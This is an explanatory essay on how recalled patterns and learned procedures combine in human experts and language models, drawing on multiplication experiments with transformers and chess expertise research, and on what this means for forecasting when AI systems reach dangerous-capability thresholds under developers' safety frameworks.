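# Pattern recognition and procedural reasoning in forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities

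## Recognised patterns, procedures and capability forecasts

People become skilled in two broad ways. They remember cases, as when a doctor recognises a rash or a chess master a familiar cluster of pieces, and they learn rules that work on new cases, as when an accountant balances a new client's books. Psychologists have long studied how experts combine the two, and AI researchers now study the same question in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The answer matters for forecasting when these models will be able to do serious harm, because skill built on remembered cases and skill built on rules can look identical in a test and then develop very differently.

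A pattern is an arrangement that a person or model recognises from earlier cases and associates with a response. A store of patterns is all the patterns someone can recognise, together with their responses. A procedure is a sequence of steps that gives correct results on any case it covers, including new ones.

### Two ways to multiply

Suppose Ann knows the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 by heart and nothing else about multiplying, while Ben has learned long multiplication. Both can answer at once that 7 × 8 is 56. But 47 × 36 is outside the table, so Ann can only guess. Ben multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282 and 47 by 30 to get 1,410, then adds them to get 1,692. A teacher who sets questions only from the table will give both of them full marks.

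A harder test may not separate them either. Suppose Ann goes on to memorise 90% of the 8,100 products of two-digit numbers, and Ben gets one single-digit product in forty wrong. Ben needs four single-digit products to multiply a pair of two-digit numbers, so he also scores about 90% (0.975⁴), ignoring slips in the addition. Their scores would differ sharply on four-digit numbers. Ben needs sixteen single-digit products for each question and would still get about 67% right, while Ann would face 81 million possible questions, far too many to memorise.

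| | Ann (memorised products) | Ben (long multiplication with slips) |
|---|---|---|
| Score on two-digit numbers | 90% | 90% |
| Score on four-digit numbers | 0% | 67% |
| What 90% on four-digit numbers would take | Memorising about 73 million products | One slip in about 150 single-digit products |

Ann would have to learn ten thousand times as much as she has so far, while Ben would have to become about four times as careful. A forecaster who saw only that both scored 90% would have no reason to predict different dates for them.

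What a neural network, the kind of program that underlies language models, learns can depend heavily on what its training material contains. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to multiply four-digit numbers. Trained only on questions and answers, it got fewer than 1% of products right. A somewhat larger network did no better, though a far larger model in earlier work levelled off at 95%. The small network learned the four digits towards the ends of the eight-digit answer, but never the middle four, which depend on many pairs of digits at once. The researchers then trained a network of the same size on worked solutions (for 12 × 34: 48, then 360, then the running sum of 408) and deleted the written steps a few at a time until only the question and answer remained. This network got every product right. By the end it wrote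 no working, but the researchers found a structure inside it that stored the products of digit pairs and retrieved them when needed, which shows that a model may still have a procedure when it shows no steps.

Such a procedure can work on numbers far longer than those in training. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports that a network with just 321 parameters gave exact answers on numbers 683 times as long as those it was trained on. The network was laid out so that each step of long multiplication involved only neighbouring cells. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), models practised the written method with an external memory on numbers of up to 20 digits, and stayed accurate on numbers orders of magnitude longer. In both cases the researchers supplied the procedure, through the network's layout or the training examples, so neither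 result shows a model discovering it from answers alone.

Large commercial models are harder to classify. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested models from the Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI families. It measured the difficulty of a product as its total number of digits times its number of non-zero digits, so 47 × 36 has a difficulty of 16, and two five-digit numbers without zeros have a difficulty of 100. Beyond 100, accuracy was often close to zero. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so the trouble lay in the calculation. This fall in accuracy is weak evidence about the kind of skill the models have. A patchy table could explain it, but Ben's scores fall with length too. As Balter and colleagues point out, if each step fails independently with probability *p*, then *N* steps all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, which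 shrinks quickly as *N* grows.

Most skills fall somewhere between pure recognition and pure procedure. To multiply 47 × 36, Ben recalls 7 × 6, 4 × 6, 7 × 3 and 4 × 3, then follows a procedure to combine them. With a hundred memorised products, the same procedure works for whole numbers of any length. People can also use recognition to choose a procedure. Someone with enough experience to notice that 49 and 51 are each one away from 50 can rewrite 49 × 51 as 50² − 1 and quickly get 2,499, and the algebra guarantees that the answer is right. Chess players do something similar when a familiar position suggests a move and they calculate ahead to check it.

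Language models may also combine pattern recognition with procedural reasoning. Balter and colleagues gave two Qwen models extra training in a single multiplication method, and accuracy fell. They interpret the drop as a sign that the models already chose a method to suit each problem. This inference is indirect, since extra training can lower accuracy for other reasons.

### How language models come by their skill

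The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they run an enormous amount of text through a neural network, which learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. They adjust the network's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, to reduce its mistakes. In later training, people rate the model's answers, or a program checks its solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever led to good ones. Because developers do not write the skills in by hand, they can know that a model solves a class of problems without knowing whether it relies on stored patterns, a procedure or some mixture.

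Many models now produce reasoning tokens, which are text in which they break a problem into steps and compare possible solutions before giving a final answer. Producing this text takes computing power at every use, but it gives a model room to carry out a procedure, much as paper does for Ben. An agent is a model with software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line. An agent that can run programs can also use a procedure that its own weights lack. Bai and colleagues note that some recent commercial models may succeed at long multiplication this way.

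A case is out of distribution when it is unlike the examples in a model's training data. A new case can still resemble those examples. If the training text included most two-digit products but not 89 × 67, that product would be new but similar to the rest, whereas a 40-digit product would be out of distribution for a model trained only on short ones. Outsiders can seldom tell with confidence whether a case is out of distribution, because many developers disclose little about their training data. Sometimes that data includes the test questions, which researchers call contamination. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers neither track nor disclose contamination, and it can inflate a score by letting a model recall answers, as Ann does.

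### Forecasts, jumps and thresholds

A capability forecast is a dated, checkable statement about what AI models will be able to do, ideally with a probability attached. Many forecasts start from a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) on one scale, on which the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. Extending this trend for three years gives a score of about 4.4 units in October 2028, which corresponds to tasks that would take a person about 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). This assumes that the trend holds, and the paper notes that it may already have changed.

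A jump is a result that is further ahead of the fitted trend, measured in months of progress, than the usual scatter. On a trend of 0.55 units a year, a model that scores 0.32 units above the line is seven months ahead. This is a jump if models usually fall within two months of the trend, but not if they commonly fall six or eight months to either side. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, placed Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 about seven months ahead of trend on cyber benchmarks.

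A dangerous capability is a model ability that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or assisting biological weapons work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers prepare for dangerous capabilities by setting thresholds, levels of capability at which they undertake to add safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, High, if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and safeguards must then be in place before release. The upper threshold, Critical, applies to models that could create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards for these even during development.

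METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found something similar in most developers' safety policies (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds alert thresholds, which flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Such an alert is a small forecast, and Google may adjust it if progress speeds up and the safety margin becomes too small.

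Testing a finished model can leave very little time to build protections. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It had rated earlier models no higher than High. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that this finding and a separate security incident had led the company to slow down. It had paused one form of training on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. By 3 September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had confirmed the Critical rating and released the model with stronger protections. A sound forecast some months earlier would have given it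 more time to build them.

### Two mistakes

Such a forecast can be wrong if it assumes that a high score will carry over to new situations. *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025) compares six methods of finding past tasks that resemble the current one. Methods that scored 84% with familiar objects dropped to 59% when the same kinds of task involved new ones, so a forecast based only on the 84% would have been too high. Methods that searched abstract summaries of the steps lost only 11 percentage points. The test had just 40 queries and measured only retrieval, a small part of what an agent does, so the results are weak evidence about agents in general.

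A forecasting formula can depend on the same assumption. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to estimate how much a new model would help someone do harm from a weighted sum of its public benchmark scores, with weights fitted to earlier trials on human subjects. This would save months of work, and the proposal keeps human trials for spot checks and for models whose estimate passes a set limit. But the weights remain valid only while a benchmark score reflects roughly the same mix of recall and procedure as it did in the older models. The best predictors for biology may also differ from those for cyberattack.

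It is also a mistake to assume that skill built from patterns cannot extend to new situations. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that language models' apparent reasoning reflects statistical regularities in their training data, and that nothing in the training guarantees logical consistency. That may well be true, but the lack of a guarantee does not mean that a model cannot handle new situations. Ben offers no guarantee either, but still gets two thirds of the four-digit products right.

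Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Models did much better. In late 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's publication. It also scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI. The ARC-AGI result is the most relevant to the forecasters' mistake because the test's designers built it to resist memorisation, whereas a rising score on ordinary mathematics problems does not show what kind of skill produced it. For dangerous capabilities, expecting too little transfer can leave a capable model without safeguards, while expecting too much can lead a developer to add them early, at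 some expense.

To avoid both, a forecaster can first estimate how many patterns human experts in the field know and how much of their performance comes from recognition, then judge whether people or models can learn the field from cases at all. The forecaster next compares a model's results on common and unfamiliar cases that obey the same rules, and measures how much reasoning tokens and search improve them. This evidence can be used to calculate when steady learning would produce a sudden rise in success on a whole task, and to estimate the odds of a jump by a given date. Forecasts of cyberattack and biological misuse both need these steps, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common thresholds based on expected harm, finds that data on biological risk are scarcer.

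## Estimating how many patterns an expert knows

Most of what psychologists know about how many patterns an expert knows comes from chess, where researchers can measure skill precisely. A player's Elo rating measures playing strength from wins and losses, and a player rated 200 above an opponent scores about 76% of the points in their games. Masters are rated at least 2,200. Players in the Expert class are rated 2,000 to 2,200, and class A players, who are good amateurs, are rated 1,800 to 2,000.

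### Finding the right move early

Between 1938 and 1943 Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and tournament player, showed chess players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. He published the results in Dutch in 1946, and they appear in English in *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978). The table gives the averages for one position. A half-move is a single move by one side.

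| | Five grandmasters | Five Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Deepest line, in half-moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Moves mentioned in all | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Quality of the chosen move | 8.2 | 5.2 |

The grandmasters and the Experts considered about the same number of moves and looked about equally far ahead. Yet four of the five grandmasters chose a move that would almost certainly have won the game, and none of the Experts did. De Groot concluded that grandmasters see at once what matters in a position, so they analyze better moves.

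With five players in a group, de Groot could have detected only a large difference in search. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gave the same position to 48 Swiss players and again found no reliable difference in maximum search depth or in the number of positions examined. Average depth did rise with skill, by about 0.6 half-moves for every 200 Elo points. Masters considered 3.2 first moves on average and class A players 6.5, which suggests that masters were quicker to discard bad ones. In harder positions, however, Campitelli and Gobet found that stronger players searched much deeper than weaker ones. De Groot's result therefore does not rule out calculation as part of masters' advantage, but it gave psychologists a reason to look for that advantage in what masters remember.

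De Groot briefly showed four chess players a series of positions and asked them to reconstruct each one from memory. According to *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998), the grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly after seeing them for two to five seconds, while the weakest player, of about class A strength, barely reached 50%.

### Marking where one chunk ends

People can hold only a handful of items in short-term memory. If a chess master can hold about five and still remembers more than twenty pieces, each item must contain four or five pieces. Psychologists call such an item a chunk, meaning a familiar group of elements that memory treats as one unit.

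Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, looked for the chunks directly. They tested a master, a class A player and a beginner on two tasks. In the recall task, the players saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, the master placed 62% of the pieces correctly at the first attempt, the class A player 34% and the beginner 18%. On a second set of positions, none taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces, they scored 81%, 49% and 33%.

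When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. A generally superior memory therefore cannot explain the master's scores. (Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, where a few familiar groups turn up by chance.)

In the copying task, the position stayed in view on a second board, and a video camera recorded each time the player looked back at it. Chase and Simon assumed that players take in one chunk per glance. Pieces placed after the same glance were seldom more than two seconds apart. When the player looked back before placing the next piece, the gap averaged about three seconds. The recall task has no glances to count, so Chase and Simon used the pauses instead. They treated successive pieces placed within two seconds of each other as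 part of the same chunk, and a longer pause as the start of a new one.

To check this rule, they compared each piece with the one placed before it, recording whether either attacked or defended the other, whether the two stood on adjacent squares, and whether they shared a colour or type. Successive pieces within a chunk had many of these relations, while pieces on either side of a long pause had about as many as expected by chance. The mix of relations within a glance also closely matched the mix within a two-second interval (correlation 0.89), which is good evidence that the same groups appear in both tasks.

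The master's first chunk from a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.6 for the class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of familiar kinds, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king with its defenders. If all three players had the same short-term memory, as the theory assumed, they should have recalled about the same number of chunks, but the master averaged 7.7 per position and the beginner 5.3.

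### From recall scores to a count

A few dozen positions draw on only a small part of the patterns a master knows, so recall tests alone cannot show how many there are. In *A Simulation of Memory for Chess Positions*, Simon and Gilmartin (1972) approached the problem with MAPP, a computer program that stored chess patterns and was tested on the same recall task as people. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the program picked out a conspicuous piece and tried to match the cluster around it to a stored pattern. If it found a match, it put a label for that pattern into a short-term memory with room for seven labels, then moved on to another piece. Finally, it rebuilt the position from the labels.

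According to Gobet, MAPP recalled more than class A players and less than masters, and it put back the same groups of pieces as people did. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated from these results, without simulating stronger play, and estimated that 10,000 to 100,000 chunks would be enough to reach the level of grandmasters. The figure of 50,000 that other authors often quote is a round number within this range. It gives only the order of magnitude, which is that a master knows tens of thousands of patterns rather than thousands or millions.

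Simon compared the number to the vocabulary of a competent English speaker and thought that players would need at least ten years to learn that many chunks. Learning 50,000 chunks in ten years means learning about 14 a day. According to the theory, a chunk takes about eight seconds to learn, so all 50,000 would take only about 111 hours. Players presumably spend most of the ten years on other things, including relearning what they have forgotten.

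### What each doubling of the store adds

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, later ran a simulation with much larger stores. They trained a simplified version of CHREST, a program that models how chess players see and remember positions, on several thousand positions from grandmasters' games. In each position, the program looked at twenty random squares and learned the groups of pieces within two squares of them, together with their exact locations. They periodically paused training to test the program on 50 new positions, again with twenty looks at each, about as many as a person would make in five seconds. They continued until the program had stored 70,000 chunks.

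Recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, and this curve explained more than 98% of the variation in the program's scores. If *N* is the number of chunks, the law is

recall = *a* + *b* log *N*,

where *a* and *b* are constants. Replacing *N* with 2*N* adds *b* log 2 to the result, whatever *N* was to begin with. Every doubling of the store therefore adds the same number of percentage points, but each doubling takes twice as many new chunks as the one before. The table shows this with invented numbers, for a player who recalls 65% with 10,000 chunks and gains five points per doubling.

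| Chunks in the store | Recall | New chunks needed for the last five points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 65% | |
| 20,000 | 70% | 10,000 |
| 40,000 | 75% | 20,000 |
| 80,000 | 80% | 40,000 |

This is probably because common patterns are learned early and help with many positions, while patterns learned later are rarer and help with few. A student who learns 5,000 chunks a year doubles their total in the second year, but needs two more years for the next doubling and four for the one after that. If the number of chunks an AI model knew doubled every year, its recall would rise by five percentage points a year. The law must fail as recall approaches 100%, and it describes memory for positions, not strength at chess.

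Estimates of how many chunks a master knows are rough because they are worked out from recall scores, and a small error in the score produces a large error in the count. If recall rises five points each time the number of chunks doubles, a score that is five points too high doubles the estimate. The whole range from 10,000 to 100,000 chunks covers only 3.3 doublings, or about 17 points of recall. Chase and Simon's master scored 19 points higher on one set of positions than on the other. On the same curve, those two scores would give estimates that differ by a factor of about 14 for the same person. Testing the program and the players on the same positions can reduce this error, but other differences between them remain. For example, Gobet and Simon's program lost no points for misplaced pieces.

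### Whether patterns are tied to a place on the board

The psychologist Dennis Holding argued in 1985 and again in 1992 that the estimate of 50,000 was much too high. He reasoned that the count falls by half if a player uses the same chunk for a group of pieces in either color, and falls further if that chunk also covers the same group elsewhere on the board. On this view, a player remembers something like "a bishop attacks a knight that a pawn protects", but not which squares the pieces occupy.

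The point about colour was mistaken because, as Gobet and Simon point out, Simon and Gilmartin's program already treated matching white and black groups as one chunk. Even if the point were right, it would only halve the estimate of 50,000, which would still be in the range. Location could matter far more. A two-by-two block of squares fits on a chessboard in 49 places, so a player who ignored location might need one chunk where another player needed dozens.

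Chess players have good reasons to remember which squares the pieces occupy. Gobet and Simon describe a white bishop defended by a pawn. With the bishop on e3, near the middle, and the pawn on d2, the bishop controls nine squares of an otherwise empty board. If both pieces move three columns to the right and four rows up, the pawn still defends the bishop, but the bishop controls only one square.

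Gobet and Simon used mirror images to test whether chunks record only the relations between pieces or also the squares they stand on. They showed people chess positions unchanged, flipped top to bottom (in effect swapping the two players' sides), flipped left to right, or flipped both ways. A flip moves the pieces to different squares but keeps every attack and defence, and apart from the right to castle it does not change who stands better. If chunks recorded only relations, people should remember all four versions equally well.

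Flipping a position left to right makes it less familiar than flipping it top to bottom, because it moves most kings to the side where players seldom see them, while a top-to-bottom flip keeps them on their usual side. In a database of 10,500 games, more than 80% of kings were on the right-hand side of the board from White's view after twenty moves, and fewer than 10% were on the far left.

Twenty-five players, only five of them masters, saw each position for five seconds. None seemed to notice how the researchers had altered the boards. Scores were similar for the unchanged boards and those flipped top to bottom, and also for the two versions with a left-to-right flip, so the table combines each pair. The program's scores are averages over all the sizes of its store.

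| | Unchanged or flipped top to bottom | Flipped left to right or both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Masters (5) | 77.3% | 62.9% |
| Experts (11) | 49.7% | 38.6% |
| Class A players (9) | 34.5% | 27.5% |
| Program | 64.3% | 52.9% |

Each group of players lost about a fifth of its recall when the board was flipped left to right. The average loss was 10.3 percentage points, close to the program's 11.4. Players mostly left out more pieces rather than misplacing more, as one would expect if they recognised fewer chunks.

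Masters still recalled 62.9% of the pieces on these flipped boards, but this does not show that they ignore location. The program had no patterns that work anywhere on the board, and it also kept most of its recall, because many groups of pieces occur on both sides. By comparison, it recalled at most 23.4% of a random position.

Gobet and Simon acknowledge a weakness in the test. A mirror image changes the directions between pieces as well as their locations, so a defender that stood to the left of a piece now stands to its right. A chunk that recorded direction but not location would also fail on a flipped board. Pertti Saariluoma, a Finnish psychologist, cut positions into quarters and swapped two of them without turning them round, which changed the pieces' locations but kept the directions within each quarter. Players remembered the displaced quarters even less well than random positions,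 though they may have paid less attention to parts that looked odd. Saariluoma then built positions from quarters of four different games, each in its original place. Players remembered these about as well as real positions, even though the board as a whole made little sense. Together with the results from flipped boards, these experiments are strong evidence that much of what masters recognise is tied to particular squares.

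The evidence refutes Holding's main reason for a lower count. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, go further and conclude that the original estimate is not inflated. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the estimate also depends on how many chunks a player can hold at once and how large they are, and later experiments contradict the 1973 assumptions about both.

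### Larger chunks with open slots

Holding made two other criticisms that Gobet and Simon accept. One is that masters' chunks are larger than Chase and Simon thought. The other is that masters must be able to store positions in long-term memory within seconds. Under the original theory, players hold a briefly shown position only in short-term memory, so another task before the recall test should erase most of it. In experiments, such a task does little harm to recall.

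In *Chunks in expert memory*, Gobet and Clarkson attribute the small chunks that Chase and Simon found partly to how the 1973 study was done. Chase and Simon tested only one master, who was in his forties and out of practice. Also, a hand can pick up only four or five chess pieces at a time, and when players pause to reach for more, the two-second rule counts the pause as the end of a chunk. Gobet and Clarkson tested twelve people, four of them masters, with both a physical board and a computer. On the computer, masters produced chunks of up to 15 pieces. In most cases players recalled no more than three chunks, fewer than the seven MAPP had room for.

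Gobet and Simon proposed template theory to account for these results. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and open slots. The core contains about a dozen pieces, typically from a position that often follows a well-known opening. The slots hold whatever varies from game to game, such as the location of a piece or a smaller chunk, and a player can fill them quickly. This explains how a master can store a position in seconds even though learning a new template may take hours. Gobet and Simon expect masters to know several thousand templates, Experts to have them only for positions that often arise in their own games, and weaker players to have few.

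When a store contains templates, the number of patterns in it is a less reliable guide to the number of positions it covers. A template with four slots that can each hold any of ten chunks fits 10,000 different positions. Ann's multiplication table has no slots, so each product needs its own entry. A master's memory is somewhere between her table and Ben's procedure, because it can handle a new position if the core is familiar and the differences fit the slots.

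### Whether chunks carry meaning

Alexandre Linhares and colleagues object that patterns of pieces on squares cannot fully explain expertise, because experts grasp the meaning of a position. They can see that two positions are alike even when the pieces stand on different squares, for example because the same kind of attack works in both. If players recognise positions by such abstract relations, a chunk must record what the pieces are doing as well as where they are.

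*Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) summarises the dispute. Linhares and Brum found that stronger players were better at grouping positions by their abstract relations. Bilalić and Gobet replied that the players did so because the researchers told them to, and that they could group positions by appearance if given other instructions. Linhares and Brum answered that the instructions could not explain the difference in skill, since novices could not group positions abstractly even when asked.

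Both sides may be right about different tasks, since a recall test rewards people for remembering squares and a grouping test rewards them for noticing ideas. Gobet and Simon accept that masters have some general concepts, such as the fork (an attack on two pieces at once), and that many different patterns may call up the same plan. The estimate of 50,000 is for recognisable arrangements, and the number of ideas they lead to could be much smaller. How arrangements connect to ideas matters more to a forecaster than the exact count, because a person or model that connects many arrangements to one idea is more likely to cope with a new one.

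Gong and colleagues also tested how well researchers can identify a chunk. They compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. Each person saw the same position several times, and the researchers counted pieces as a chunk if the person recalled them together on two attempts. This method does not depend on pauses, so it works for older people who place pieces slowly. In one case it found one chunk of six pieces where the two-second rule found three chunks, the largest with four pieces.

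The players differed from the non-players on nearly every measure of their chunks, and among the rated players the size of the largest chunk rose with skill. But the non-players also recalled some pieces in groups, even though they had no chess patterns to draw on, so a recalled group is not always a stored pattern.

### Other counts and other fields

In a separate estimate, *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) examined how soon players leave known opening lines. Using this and an assumption about the number of continuations at each move, it estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. This does not confirm the figure of 50,000 chunks, because a memorised move is not a chunk. It does suggest, without relying on recall tests or simulated memory, that masters know a very large number of specific cases.

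Patterns seem to matter early in chess training. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment by Isidoro Astudillo-Sandoval and colleagues with 51 students who had six to 24 months of basic training. The students saw 20 real and 20 random positions for five seconds each and remembered the real ones better. Recall of real positions was the best single predictor of skill and explained 35% of the differences between students, while tests of planning and mental flexibility did not predict skill. However, the researchers estimated each student's rating from only ten puzzles, and a correlation cannot show whether knowing more patterns makes people play better or whether playing well helps them remember positions.

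Experts outside chess also remember meaningful material from their own field better than novices. Gobet lists studies of Go, bridge, music, electronics, computer programming and basketball. A forecaster could give security specialists the same five-second test with excerpts of code, for instance. The results would show whether the specialists recognise familiar patterns. To estimate how many patterns they know, the forecaster would also need to run the test on a program that learns from the field's own material.

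## Separating recognition from calculation in expert play

Recall tests show that chess masters know a great many patterns, but not how much of their playing strength comes from them. Masters also use look-ahead search, working out the consequences of possible moves several steps ahead. Researchers separate recognition from search by changing the conditions of play. They can cut the time per move, which should harm search more than recognition, because people recognise a familiar position within seconds. They can also give experts unfamiliar kinds of position, where calculation works as before but fewer stored patterns apply.

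### Less time per move

In a simultaneous match, one player faces several opponents at once and has only a fraction of the usual time for each move. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played national teams of four to eight strong players. He performed at a rating only slightly below his usual one. *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) reports that he still played like one of the six or so best players in the world. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition contributes much more than look-ahead search to play at this level.

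Two psychologists, Chabris and Hearst, objected in 2003 that the study did not report how much Kasparov's results varied. Gobet replied in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* with figures that included four more matches. Kasparov's median performance was 2,682 Elo, and the middle half of his results spanned 203.5 points. Grandmasters are rated about 2,500, so he usually still played like a strong grandmaster. But his results varied so much that it is uncertain how much playing strength he lost. The matches also did not remove search entirely, since a player can look a move or two ahead even in a few seconds.

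Chabris and Hearst collected their own data from six years of a tournament in Monaco, where leading grandmasters played both rapid games and blindfold games, which are played without seeing the board. The researchers compared these with classical games between the same players. A strong chess program checked every move, and the researchers generally counted a move as a blunder if the program rated it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best move. The last column of the table assumes 38 moves per player, the average for a master game.

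| | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves | Games per blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 | 5.2 |
| Rapid | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 | 3.8 |
| Blindfold | About the same as rapid | 7.63 | 3.4 |

Chabris and Hearst took these results as evidence that search matters more than Gobet and Simon had allowed. Blunders rose by 36.5% from classical to rapid games, and the pattern was the same when they counted only mistakes worth three, six or nine pawns. The difference between rapid and blindfold games was too small to be reliable. It is also hard to interpret, because players may have chosen safer moves when they could not see the board.

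Gobet argued that the same figures support recognition as an explanation of skill. The players had less than a sixth as much time, yet made fewer than two extra blunders per thousand moves. If skill depended mainly on search, and players examined positions at a steady rate, he would have expected a much larger increase.

That expectation is doubtful, because the number of possible lines grows so quickly with depth. A player who considers *b* moves at each turn and looks *d* half-moves ahead has *N* = *b*^*d* lines to examine, so

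*d* = log *N* / log *b*.

If a player considers four moves at each turn, about as many as a master does, examining only a sixth as many lines reduces search depth by log 6 / log 4, or about 1.3 half-moves. For a player who considers thirty moves at each turn, the loss is only about 0.5 half-moves. Even someone who relied entirely on search might therefore blunder only a little more often in rapid games, so the small increase in blunders does not show that recognition dominates.

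Blunder rates for weaker players would help to settle the matter. Suppose players rated 100 points lower make 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games. Then having less time would weaken grandmasters by about 100 points, at least as measured by blunders. If only players rated 400 points lower blunder that often, the effect would be much larger. Each theory would also have to predict the size of the effect in advance, preferably at several time limits. Gobet suggests further experiments that give players extra knowledge and measure how much search it replaces. A grandmaster would need to assess the moves alongside the program, because top players lose more games through small errors than through blunders. The statistical analysis would also have to allow for the possibility that one blunder can lead to another and that a few players may have made most of them.

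Another way to measure the effect of time is to see whether the better player still wins. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) found that differences in skill predicted results less well under tighter time limits, both on an online chess server and in world championship matches. They concluded that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. This is a difficulty for the view that strong players rely mainly on fast recognition, although hurried games may also be less predictable because accidents decide more of them.

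### Unfamiliar positions

Many chess players specialise in particular openings, the sequences of moves that begin a game, and each opening tends to lead to its own kinds of position. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) asked expert players with different specialities to recall positions and solve problems from inside and outside their speciality. Within their speciality, players performed at about the level of players one standard deviation above them in general skill.

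Experts play about 200 Elo points (one standard deviation) worse when they leave familiar openings. A grandmaster rated 2,500 would then solve problems like a master rated 2,300. Recognition probably contributes more than this to a grandmaster's strength, because positions from an unfamiliar opening still contain many familiar chunks.

The players also looked further ahead and considered fewer alternatives on problems from their own openings than on other problems. The 200 points therefore include some loss from poorer search. This makes it hard to divide an expert's skill into recognition and calculation, because taking away familiar patterns changes how the expert calculates.

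Holding and Robert Reynolds removed much more of the familiarity by using partly random positions. Gobet and Charness report that stronger players were no better at recalling these positions after eight seconds but chose better moves after a few minutes' thought, which seems to show skill without recognition. Schultetus and Charness repeated the experiment and tested recall again after the players had chosen their moves. The stronger players then remembered more, which the researchers attributed to new patterns the players had formed while studying the position.

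Gobet and Simon argue instead that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine as they look ahead, and that a recall test on the starting position cannot detect this. Both explanations are possible, but players who analyse a position well also tend to remember it, so better recall afterwards does not show that recognition produced the better moves. The experiment is still good evidence that strong players keep some of their advantage when the starting position is strange.

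Familiarity can also hurt experts' performance. *Inflexibility of experts* reports that, on chess problems with a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one, experts performed about as well as players three standard deviations (some 600 Elo points) weaker. The effect was smaller in the strongest players. A position that resembles a known case but needs a different answer can therefore be a harder test than one that is plainly new.

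### Measuring depth in a simpler game

Researchers have struggled to build models that accurately predict an individual chess player's moves, which makes it hard to estimate how far ahead the player looks. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler game, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The game still has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions, so good players have plenty of room to plan.

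A computer model was fitted to each person's moves. The model gives each position a rough score by counting certain features of the board and weighting each one. It then looks ahead along the lines of play that seem best and drops the poor ones. It also overlooks some features at random, as an inattentive person would. Planning depth is the length of the line the model finds in which both sides play their best moves. The model correctly predicted 41% of the moves not used in the fitting, and also predicted how long people took and where they looked.

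Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their average rating rose by 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. The researchers attributed 36 points of this to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The weights people gave to the features did not improve, and lowered their rating by about 7 points. These parts do not add up exactly to 90. In a mobile version of the game, 1,000 users also planned more deeply as they gained experience. Their weights started out worse than those of the people in the laboratory, but improved.

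As a check on the measure, another 30 people played with 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Planning depth increased with the time available, as expected, but playing strength did not. According to the model, people with more time also overlooked more features, which cancelled the benefit of looking further ahead. Cutting an expert's thinking time may similarly change both attention and search, so the loss of strength does not measure either one alone.

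Better recognition may be the cause of the deeper search in these results, even though they seem at first to favour search over recognition. When van Opheusden and colleagues asked players to reconstruct positions from memory, the better players were more accurate on exactly the features that the model uses to judge a position. The researchers suggest that experts perceive these features more sharply, so they can evaluate more positions in the same time and plan further ahead.

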